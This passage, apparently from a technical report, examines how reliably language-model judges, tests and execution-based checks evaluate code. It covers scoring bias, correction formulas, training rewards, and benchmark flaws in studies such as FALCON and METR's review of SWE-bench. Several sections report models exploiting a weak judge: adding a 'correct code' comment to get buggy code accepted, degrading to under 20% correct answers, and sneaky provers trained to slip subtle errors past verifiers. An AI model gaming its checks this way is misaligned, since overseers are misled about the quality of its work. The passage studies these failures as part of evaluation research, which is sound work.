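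The models also reported nonexistent problems much more often than people did. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`, so it checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. The check is unsafe because it also accepts `/safedir2/notes.txt`. CriticGPT found this bug, but it also reported as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, although the task did not ask for anything else.

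Longer reviews contained more real bugs and more false ones. Models that invented more problems were also more likely to catch the planted bug. To control this balance, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate reviews, complete or partial, for each program and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

λ works much like a judge's pass mark, and a larger λ favours longer reviews. Suppose a review with one complaint scores 2.0 and another with four scores 1.4. With λ = 0.1, the short review ranks higher, by 2.1 to 1.8. With λ = 0.3, the long one ranks higher, by 2.6 to 2.3.

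Contractors who deleted or edited comments in CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false complaints. They often removed comments but seldom added any, so they helped mainly by rejecting false complaints.

A critic can also catch bugs that a simple classifier misses. The researchers trained separate models only to classify whether a program had been tampered with. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Looking for a specific fault and giving an overall verdict are evidently different skills, so a judge that answers only YES or NO may miss bugs that the same kind of model could have described.

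McAleese and colleagues could not say how many false complaints are worth accepting for each extra bug found. Answering that for training would have meant collecting ratings and training a model separately at each setting of λ, then comparing the code the models wrote, which they judged too expensive.

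## What do these errors do to a score, a ranking or a training signal?

A benchmark that relies on a judge usually reports the share of an author's programs that the judge accepts. This share includes both the correct programs that the judge recognises and the buggy ones that it misses. Let p be the true share of correct programs, s the judge's recognition rate and t its detection rate. The judge accepts a fraction s of the correct programs and a fraction 1 − t of the buggy ones, so its acceptance rate a is:

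a = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

The judge in the first section accepted 70% of correct programs (s = 0.70) and rejected 80% of incorrect ones (t = 0.80). Of the programs it reviewed, 80% were correct. Correct programs that it accepted made up 56% of the total, and incorrect programs that it accepted made up another 4%, so the programs' author would score 60% instead of 80%.

The formula can also take this form:

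a = (s + t − 1)·p + (1 − t)

An author with no correct programs scores 1 − t, and an author with only correct programs scores s. On HumanEval, GPT-4o as judge could give scores only from 2.4% to 73.8% with Jin and Chen's shortest prompt, and from 0% to 26.8% with their longest. If those rates held for an author that was right 90% of the time, it would score 67% with the short prompt and 24% with the long one. Two authors whose true shares of correct programs differed by ten points would score about seven points apart with the short prompt and fewer than three with the long one.

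Missed bugs raise a code author's score, and false rejections lower it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two effects cancel out when p = (1 − t)/(2 − s − t), where p is the share of the author's programs that are correct, s is the share of correct programs the judge accepts, and t is the share of incorrect programs it rejects. In the paper's example, s = 0.90 and t = 0.70, so the effects cancel out for an author that is right 75% of the time. The judge overrates authors that are right less often than that and underrates those that are right more often. GPT-4o with the short prompt would underrate any author that was right more than about 8% of the time.

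### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows a judge's two rates can work back from the acceptance rate to the true share of correct programs:

p = (a + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

For the judge in the first section, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.80 − 1), or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

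The correction fails when s + t = 1, because the judge then accepts correct and buggy programs equally often and its score contains no information about the author. If the sum is below 1, the judge accepts buggy programs more often than correct ones, a case that Lee and colleagues exclude. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in a, s or t and can give an answer below 0% or above 100%.

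In practice, somebody has to estimate s and t from programs with known labels. Suppose a judge has s = 0.90 and t = 0.70, and half of an author's programs are correct. If the rates are measured on 100 correct and 100 buggy programs, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, even if the judge assesses an unlimited number of further programs. With GPT-4-turbo's Python rates in the CoderEval experiment (s = 0.46 and t = 0.65), the same number of labels would give a margin of about 60 points, too wide to be useful.

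### How a better author can get a worse score

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled programs and the test programs. The next example uses invented numbers to show what can happen when they differ. Author B is better than author A but writes unusual code, and the judge recognises only 70% of B's correct programs.

| | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|
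| Programs that are correct | 70% | 80% |
| Recognition rate (s) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Detection rate (t) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Judge's score | 72.6% | 62.4% |
| Score corrected with the author's own rates | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Score corrected with A's rates | 70.0% | 52.4% |

The judge ranks A ahead by about ten points, although B is really ahead by ten. Correcting both scores with A's rates makes the mistake worse, because the formula divides the gap between the scores by 0.58, which widens it to almost 18 points. A smaller difference in recognition rates can also reverse the ranking. B would still rank below A if the judge recognised 82% of B's correct programs.

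The evidence that judges reject unusual code this often is weak, but B's recognition rate could be lower for another reason. A better author solves harder problems, and judges in *Variation in Verification* recognised correct answers less often when the problems were hard. They also missed more of a strong author's mistakes, which would raise B's score, so the two effects together could raise or lower it.

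Correcting a score with a judge's overall error rates can fail badly on real code, as GPT-4-turbo's verdicts in the CoderEval experiment show. The judge accepted 53% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct. Across all the Java code, it accepted 72% of correct functions and 50% of incorrect ones. Correcting the 53% with those rates gives an estimate that only about 14% of the human-written functions were correct.

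*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like the one in the invented example, using real data, though not on code. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points.

| How the lead was estimated | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
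|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each author's own rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large, s + t − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Measuring the rates separately for each author removed the confident wrong result, but the margins of error then covered most of the possible range. PPI++ starts from human labels for the author's answers and uses the verdicts only to refine the estimate, so it relies mostly on the labels when the judge is poor. It put the right author first but greatly overstated the lead.

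Fiedler recommends comparing s + t − 1 across authors before applying the same rates to all of them, but shared rates can still give a wrong result when this check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the check found none and the two authors were practically tied, yet shared rates put Qwen ahead by six to nine points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes letting the rates vary between groups of outputs, which would help if the groups captured what makes an author's outputs hard to judge.

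A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own can completely reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for questions with two possible answers when every model being judged correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A model then loses a point for each of the judge's 20 mistakes that it corrects, because the judge marks the correct answer wrong. A model that corrects 5 of the mistakes and repeats the other 15 is right 85 times but scores 95, while a better model that corrects 15 is right 95 times but scores 85.

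Programs can be wrong in many ways, so an author will repeat the judge's exact mistake less often, and the reversal should be weaker. But rankings can change a lot even when there are more than two possible answers. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to rank the ten best models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the order changed substantially, even though Llama was right 79% of the time.

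### Combining fourteen judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to get better scores by combining judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of those sets.

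Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but detected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest detection rate, 53.5%, and the lowest recognition rate, 83.8%. This leniency is the opposite of the strictness that Jin and Chen found, but these judges were assessing comments on code, and they saw the student's program, the test results and a corrected program. Their rates should not be used to correct scores for code itself.

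The leniency barely changed the average score, because about 92.5% of the feedback was valid. But it made the six authors hard to tell apart. Their true scores ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%, and a judge with s = 0.96 and t = 0.25 would shrink that nine-point difference to about two points.

Majority voting among the fourteen judges did not help much. In the raw data, the worst single judge misjudged one author's score by 17.6 percentage points, while the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. Much of this error came from missing or badly formatted verdicts. After the researchers repaired many of them, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points, but the vote still detected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

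Voting cannot correct mistakes that the judges share. If fourteen judges each missed 75% of invalid feedback independently, only about 2% of invalid items would get past all of them. In fact, 26% did.

A veto, which rejected any feedback that at least four judges called invalid, worked better. It raised detection to 30.9%, kept recognition at 95.5% and cut the largest error to 2.8 points. The researchers needed labelled data to choose the threshold of four, and the rule suits judges that seldom reject valid work. If fourteen judges each wrongly rejected a quarter of correct programs, independently of one another, a veto by four would reject almost half of the correct programs.

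The researchers' most accurate method fitted the acceptance formula to all the verdicts at once. It estimated 14 true scores and 28 judge rates from the 196 acceptance rates, one for each pair of author and judge. Without human labels, many solutions fit the same data. For example, acceptance rates of 80% and 90% could come from a perfect judge assessing two authors that are right 80% and 90% of the time, or from a judge that accepts everything correct and half of the errors, assessing authors that are right 60% and 80% of the time.

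Labels rule out some of these solutions. With no labelled authors, the method's largest error averaged 15.8 points. With one, it did about as well as the veto, and with five, its error on the sixth author averaged 1.2 points. But the six authors were similar, so guessing that each one's score equals the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The method also assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every author, and that assumption failed for author B.

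### How many human labels can a judge save?

Having people label some of each author's programs avoids that assumption. Suppose a judge accepts 62% of an author's 10,000 programs. People check 200 of these and find that 79% are correct, while the judge accepted 61% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate was 18 points too low on that sample, so adding 18 points to the 62% gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

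Dorner and colleagues asked how much labelling a judge can save with methods like this. In their set-up, people label a random sample, the judge can assess any number of further programs, and the estimate must be unbiased, which means right on average, whatever the judge's rates are. They prove that the verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most:

1/(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Their main theorem concerns a judge whose verdicts on an author's programs are at least 50% accurate, but no more accurate than the author. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most two, and people still need to label at least half as many programs as they would without the judge, however many verdicts it gives.

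Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are correct and the judge gets 100 verdicts wrong. If it catches all 100 buggy programs, its 100 mistakes are all false rejections, so half of the 200 programs it rejects are correct. If it misses 40 bugs, it catches 60 and falsely rejects 60 correct programs, so half of its rejections are still wrong. However the 100 mistakes are split between missed bugs and false rejections, no more than half of the judge's rejections are right.

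The theorem's limit applies to any judge that is no more accurate than one that accepts every program. That judge's accuracy is p, the share of the author's programs that are correct, so the limit gets harder to avoid as the author improves. When 95% of an author's programs are correct, the judge must be right more than 95% of the time to avoid it. A judge weaker than the author can still do this if checking a solution is easier than writing one.

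For author B in the invented example, the judge is right 69.6% of the time and B is right 80% of the time, so the limit applies. By the formula, unlimited verdicts would reduce the labels needed from 1,000 to about 900, which is far below the maximum saving. The limit does not apply to author A, whose programs the judge assesses with 83% accuracy, but the project would still need about 645 labels.

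In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues with yes/no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two. Having the judge give a probability instead helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. The limit also rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the author. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the author could at best multiply the labels by eight.

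Jain and colleagues shared a judge's rates between authors. This can save more labels than the theorem allows, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Finding the best few candidates may also take less work than measuring each one precisely. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a cheap judge's bias was a more cost-effective way to find them than paying for a frontier judge, though only the frontier judge found all of the top candidates.

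### What a judge rewards in training

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic training data. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several programs for a task, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the highest-scoring ones.

If a judge's errors were random, training would still favour correct code. With a reward of 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one, correct programs would receive an average reward of s and buggy ones 1 − t. The difference is again s + t − 1, so a poor judge would slow training without changing its direction.

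A judge's errors can change the direction of training when they are more common on some kinds of program than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90% of conventional correct programs, 50% of unusual correct ones and 70% of programs with a subtle bug. If the model being trained can solve a task in both a conventional and an unusual way, training favours the conventional one. On a harder task, the model's conventional attempts may all have a subtle bug while an unusual one is correct. Training would then favour the buggy attempts, because the judge accepts programs like them more often than unusual correct ones.

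Filtering has a similar effect. If half of a code-writing model's correct programs are unusual, unusual programs will make up only 36% of the correct programs that this judge accepts. If the model trains on the accepted programs, reproduces the same mix, and its new programs go through the filter again, the share falls to 24%. A third round lowers it to 15%. The model would lose methods that work, but the judge's scores would rise, so the scores would not reveal the loss.

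A model trained on a judge's verdicts may also learn to influence the judge directly. Moon and colleagues found that a comment reading "correct code" made judges accept buggy programs more often, so training on those verdicts would reward the model for adding the comment.

### Training an author to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, deliberately used a weak judge's influence to make another model's solutions easier to check. This OpenAI study used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In the main experiments, the judge's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the other model's.

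The researchers trained the two models in rounds. First, they trained the judge to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the author model to write solutions that the judge would score highly, rewarding correct ones in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The judge's training data for the next round included both kinds of solution, so it could learn from the incorrect ones it had scored highly.

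In the version that worked best, any solution that the judge scored below average earned −1. This penalty was meant to apply even to correct solutions in the helpful role.

For comparison, the researchers also trained an author only for correctness. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at checking them. After training with the judge, the helpful author's solutions were as easy to check as they had been at the start, and many more were correct. But this author was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

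The judge also became harder to fool, and the sneaky author's mistakes became subtler. The contractors also seemed to find these mistakes harder to spot, but the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

In another experiment in the same study, the judge's score was the only reward. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, and the researchers then stopped the round. Retraining the judge on these failures generally made it last longer, and some judges eventually withstood the full 8,000 training steps. But the retraining used known correct answers, so it wouldn't help a developer who relies on a judge because no such answers are available.

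Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite those solutions so they are easy to check, while keeping the same answer. With code, the second model would have to preserve the program's behaviour on every input, and a judge would have to assume that it had.

### Results on code

A smaller model can provide a useful training signal for code when it writes tests instead of verdicts. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used unit tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model to train a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved about as much as it did when trained on ground-truth labels. This is encouraging for weak supervisors, but the reward came from running the programs, so it could not depend on how the code looked, although wrong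 tests can still reject correct code.

In *COBALT* (2026), a model could revise its program after seeing test results but could not change the tests, some of which were deliberately wrong. To keep a correct program, it had to disregard the wrong tests' results. Even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the wrong tests, and adding such tests to the training data only partly fixed this.

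A judge's false rejections could have the same effect on a coding assistant that revises its work until the judge accepts it. Repeated attempts also increase the chance that the judge accepts a buggy program. If a judge catches 80% of buggy programs and its errors are independent, an assistant that submits five different buggy versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted.

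## Does running the code remove the problem?

A judge that only reads code has to predict what the program will do, but running the program shows the actual result, however strange the code looks. For example, if a judge predicts that the majority function from the first section will lose count of the 3s in [3,1,3,2,3], running the function on that list will show that it returns 3.

Even when the code is run, the judge has to determine what the correct output is. If it has misread the specification, it will call a correct output wrong. One failing input proves there is a bug, but passing tests don't rule out bugs on other inputs, so the judge also has to choose which inputs to test.

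Whether running the code exposes a bug depends on the inputs. Suppose the specification asks for None when there is no majority, and the function lacks the second pass that checks for one. Of all lists of ten elements with three possible values, 77% have no majority, and the function is wrong on every one of them. A few random lists would expose the bug. But a tester who assumes there is always a majority will write only lists that have one, and the function will pass every test. Random tests can also miss rare bugs. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, a hundred random tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000 tests.

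### Running the judge's own repair

Jin and Chen built a filter that checks a judge's rejections by running code. It acts only when the judge rejects a program and supplies a repaired version. GPT-4o writes extra tests from the specification. The filter then runs both versions on these tests and the benchmark's own, and uses the results to decide the final verdict.

| Original program | Judge's repair | What the filter does |
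|---|---|---|
| passes | passes, with the same outputs | accepts the original, because it needed no repair |
| passes | fails | accepts the original, because the repair broke it |
| fails | passes | keeps the rejection |
| fails | fails | goes back to the benchmark's tests alone, shows the judge the failed tests and asks again, up to twice |

Suppose a judge rejects the majority function for lacking a tally and rewrites it with a counting table. If every input list is guaranteed to have a majority, both versions return the same answers and the filter accepts the original. If the specification also requires None when there is no majority, the judge is right to reject the function, and its repair adds the second pass. The two versions then return different answers on [1,2,3], so a test on that list makes the filter uphold the rejection. But if every test list has a majority, the two versions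 return the same answers and the filter overturns a correct rejection.

The next table gives the average rates for the five judges, using the prompt that asked for a verdict, an explanation and a repair.

| Collection | Correct code rejected, before | After | Buggy code accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
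| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The strictest judges gained the most. On MBPP, Llama's false rejections fell from 90.8% to 23.6%, and GPT-4o's from 88.7% to 40.0%.

The filter can't reduce missed bugs, because it only checks programs that the judge has rejected. Missed bugs rose slightly, which Jin and Chen attribute to buggy programs that passed the limited tests. The rise is too small to measure well. Four of the five judges missed 2.5 percentage points more bugs on QuixBugs, a difference of one program per judge, and Gemini missed about a point fewer on the other two collections. The filter can't have caused Gemini's fall, so changes of that size are probably noise.

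The filter in the experiment could use the benchmark's own tests, an advantage most users lack. Anyone with good tests can run them without asking a judge. The results therefore show that test results can override a bad judge's verdicts, but not how well the filter would work with model-written tests alone.

Even with this help, the judges rejected 16% to 29% of the correct programs. These were the benchmark's own solutions, which should pass its tests, so the extra tests may have caused some of the rejections. If GPT-4o wrote a wrong expected output for a test, a correct program could fail it while the judge's unnecessary repair passed, and the filter would then keep the false rejection.

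### Judging what the program did

A model can also make mistakes when it has to predict the right output for a test. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with FALCON, a system that looks for security flaws in four steps.

1. An attacker model reads the task and the changed code, then writes five to ten scripts that call each changed function with hostile inputs. The scripts do not state what the right output would be.
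2. FALCON discards any script that replaces the function under attack or produces the apparent flaw itself. It makes a further check after the run, to confirm that the function really caused the behaviour. Together, these checks removed about 11% of the scripts in one set of experiments.
3. The remaining scripts run in an isolated environment, which records inputs, outputs, errors and side effects.
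4. A crash detector and 21 hand-written rules look for signs of a successful attack in this record. If they cannot decide, a language model reads the record and the task description, but not the code.

In the bug that CriticGPT found, a program meant to open files only inside `/safedir` also accepted `/safedir2/notes.txt`. An attacker script could put a distinctive string in that file and ask the program to open it. If the program returns the string, it has read a file it should not have, and a judge can see this without understanding how the program checks paths.

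Le, Jang and colleagues measured how well different judges recognise insecure behaviour on CWEval, a set of 119 programming tasks with security tests. Three GPT-5 models wrote the programs. The table shows the results when GPT-5.2 judged the source code, when it judged the execution record, and when the rules did part or all of the judging.

| Basis for the verdict | Secure cases called insecure | Insecure cases called secure | Accuracy | Reported cost |
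|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, GPT-5.2 | 50.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | $1.227 |
| Execution record, GPT-5.2 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 88.0% | $0.634 |
| Execution record, crash detector and rules | 2.3% | 2.6% | 97.5% | $0 |
| Execution record, crash detector and rules, then GPT-5.2 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 98.6% | $0.085 |

The execution record helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but the hand-written rules alone were more accurate, and adding GPT-5.2 to them raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The smaller GPT-5 mini did just as well when combined with the rules, reaching 98.7%, although it scored only 60.0% on source code and 78.3% on execution records alone. A weaker judge can evidently do well when rules decide most cases first.

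The comparison somewhat favours execution records because each label describes one test input, and a program can withstand one attack and fail another. A judge that correctly calls the whole program insecure could therefore disagree with the label for an input the program handles safely.

The costs that the paper describes as "per example" are probably totals for the 119 tasks. Judging source code with GPT-5.2 used about 1,580 tokens per verdict, so a cost of $1.227 per verdict would mean $776 per million tokens, which is hard to believe. If the figures are totals, judging source code cost about one cent per task and FALCON's verdict cost less than a tenth of a cent. Either way, judging source code cost about 14 times as much as FALCON's verdict.

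This experiment used CWEval's own inputs, so neither cost includes writing the attacks, and the 98.6% measures how well FALCON recognises a successful attack, not how often it finds one. In a separate experiment, models wrote attack scripts for programs by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 itself produced a script that FALCON flagged for 20% of the tasks when it wrote one script per task, and for 40% when asked for 10 to 20. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, managed 14% and 17%. A weaker model may therefore judge an execution record well and still fail to find the input that exposes the flaw.

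FALCON's verdicts were also useful as feedback. GPT-5.4 mini revised its CWEval programs over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. Hidden tests then measured the share of programs that were both correct and secure, and the table shows the change in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Programs that the feedback called secure | Programs correct and secure on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
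| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a tool that scans code without running it | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model judging source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

Running the code helps little if the judge is wrong about what the code should output. The source-code judge reported steady progress that did not appear in the hidden test results. The model-written tests did no better, even though they ran the programs. The model that wrote them had to predict the right outputs, and a wrong prediction could lead GPT-5.4 mini to change code that already worked.

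FALCON also worked as a training reward. Le, Jang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that combined unit tests with a security score. When FALCON supplied the security score, 68.7% of the model's programs were both correct and secure on hidden tests, compared with 57.1% when a static analyser supplied it and 54.5% when a model trained to score code security did.

These results may not carry over to ordinary bugs. A planted string in the output is a sign of trouble whatever the program was supposed to return. But if a judge has overlooked the clause about None, nothing in the execution record looks suspicious when the majority function returns 3 for [1,2,3].

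### A reviewer whose comments must be worth reading

OpenAI's code reviewer can also run code, but it comments on a proposed change instead of giving only a yes/no verdict. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that a developer will stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They therefore want comments with a high value on this measure:

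value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves an average of 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment. The break-even point is 37.5%. If fixing the bug early would save ten hours, the break-even point drops to about 5%, so a reviewer should raise even a doubtful complaint when the possible damage is large enough.

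The reviewer starts with the proposed change, looks through the rest of the repository for relevant code, and can run commands to test a suspicion. OpenAI trained it specifically for review so that more of its comments would be correct and important. Developers can give it written instructions to report anything from every possible issue to only the most serious ones.

Human evaluators compared versions of the reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many serious problems when it saw only the changed lines, but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the repository and could run code, and the special training helped further. Because OpenAI added repository access and execution together, the comparison doesn't show how much running the code contributed. Some of the gain may have come from the added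 context, since missing context was a common cause of missed bugs in the CoderEval experiment.

In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Developers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, since a developer may follow a mistaken suggestion or ignore a correct one. They also do not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

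People may sometimes label a correct comment a "false alarm". In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired for the evaluation struggled to assess comments on code they did not maintain. She had dismissed some comments on her own code, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computing effort the reviewer needs. The reviewer found many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the author model had used on the code. More effort mostly reduced false alarms, but cutting effort hurt the reviewer's performance more on model-written code than on human-written code. The test included only bugs people had already confirmed, so it could not reveal bugs that both the people and the reviewer had missed.

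OpenAI accepts more missed bugs in its deployed reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, but prefers the opposite tradeoff for a judge that supplies training rewards. Trębacz and colleagues consider oversensitivity acceptable in such a judge, though they warn that it may teach the model being judged to write overly cautious code.

### Passing the tests is not enough

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined what happens when people review code that has passed its tests. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent's change passes if it satisfies the tests for the issue and does not break tests that passed before.

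METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects whether they would merge each of 296 changes by five AI models, without telling them which changes came from AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers' standards evidently vary, so METR divided the AI models' merge rates by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

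After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainer review than with tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Not all of these rejections mean that the tests missed a bug. The maintainers separated changes that did not fix the issue or broke other code from those that were only untidy or did not follow the project's conventions. Only the functional faults count as false acceptances by the tests, so the share of passing changes that were buggy is lower than the headline figure of one half. Still, The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors.

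The setting may also have made the maintainers stricter or more lenient than usual. They could not run the projects' automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests. The AI models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

A study of security fixes shows more precisely what a weak test can miss. In the Northwestern University paper *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) had Claude models repair 112 known bugs in 84 open-source projects. For each repair, the researchers checked whether the input that had exposed the bug still triggered it, whether the project's existing tests passed, and whether the tests that developers had added with the real fix passed.

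| Author model | Known input no longer triggers the bug | Existing tests pass | Developers' new tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, about a third of the repairs that stopped the known failure still failed the developers' tests. Nearly every repair passed the existing tests, so those tests hardly helped to find the bad ones.

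One bug was in PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated a number as text. One possible repair raises an error if either endpoint is not text. That stops the crash and passes PHP's old tests, but it also blocks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting '0' to a number. The developers' new test checks this case.

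Tests can also lose value as evidence when the model writing the code sees them. On the Go projects, 69.4% of Sonnet 4.0's repairs stopped the failure when it had not seen the program that triggered the bug, and 95.2% did when it had. The share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%, so most of the improvement was specific to the test it had seen.

Human reviewers can find some of what these tests miss. *RootSink* (2026), a collection of reproducible crashes in C and C++, cites research in which experts could tell whether a repair fixed the underlying cause or was only superficial, which could not be determined by rerunning the crash.

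### Correct code can fail a bad test

The developers' tests may sometimes be too strict, because they can check design choices that the bug report did not mention. This is a known problem with SWE-bench Verified. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were wrong, ambiguous or impossible, but OpenAI's audit in February 2026 suggests that the true figure is higher. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

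METR found far fewer such errors. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one issue. But METR did not choose these changes at random, and OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed, where unfair tests should be more common, so neither sample gives the rate for the whole benchmark.

Some bad tests are easy to detect. Researchers identified the 86 CoderEval problems they dropped by running the tests on the official solution and on an essentially empty function. If the official solution fails, the tests are unfair or broken, and if the empty function passes, they are too weak.

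This check cannot find a test that requires an unnecessary detail of the official solution, because the official solution always passes. SWE-bench Verified's official fixes, for example, all pass its tests. Finding such a test takes a second correct solution that works differently, or a person who compares the test with the specification.

A correct program can fail because of how the tests are run. Le, Shi and Xing describe an agent that fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework, and added its own test. The developers' test changed the same lines of the same file, so the evaluation software could not insert it and recorded a failure. The researchers now restore the test files before adding the developers' tests.

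In other runs, Claude Code, the agent software, waited about two minutes before each command because a hidden safety check was trying to contact a model that the researchers' system could not reach. Large projects need many commands, so an agent could run out of time and appear to have failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, the researchers surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets, and all five built for AI agents had at least one of the weaknesses they looked for. A judge should therefore find out why a run failed before attributing the failure to the code.

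### Which error does execution reduce most?

Running code is most reliable for catching false rejections. A judge that rejects a program usually gives a reason, and that reason often suggests an input to try. If the judge says that a function leaves out the last number, running it on a short list is enough to check. In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut false rejections by 27 to 40 percentage points on average, while missed bugs stayed the same or rose slightly.

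Missed bugs are harder to reduce than false rejections because the judge has raised no complaint to check. Someone has to think of an input that reveals the bug, and a weaker judge may overlook the same case as the model that wrote the code. FALCON's verdicts were right on nearly all the insecure cases in CWEval, but CWEval had supplied the revealing inputs. With tests that good, execution can reduce missed bugs as much as false rejections, but such tests are usually missing.

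A program can sometimes check a result without the expected output. If a task asks for any route between two points, a short program can confirm that the returned route ends in the right place and that every step of it exists. This check accepts every valid route. Jin and Chen suggest adding such checks to their filter. The judge still has to choose the right property to check and include every requirement, such as avoiding toll roads.

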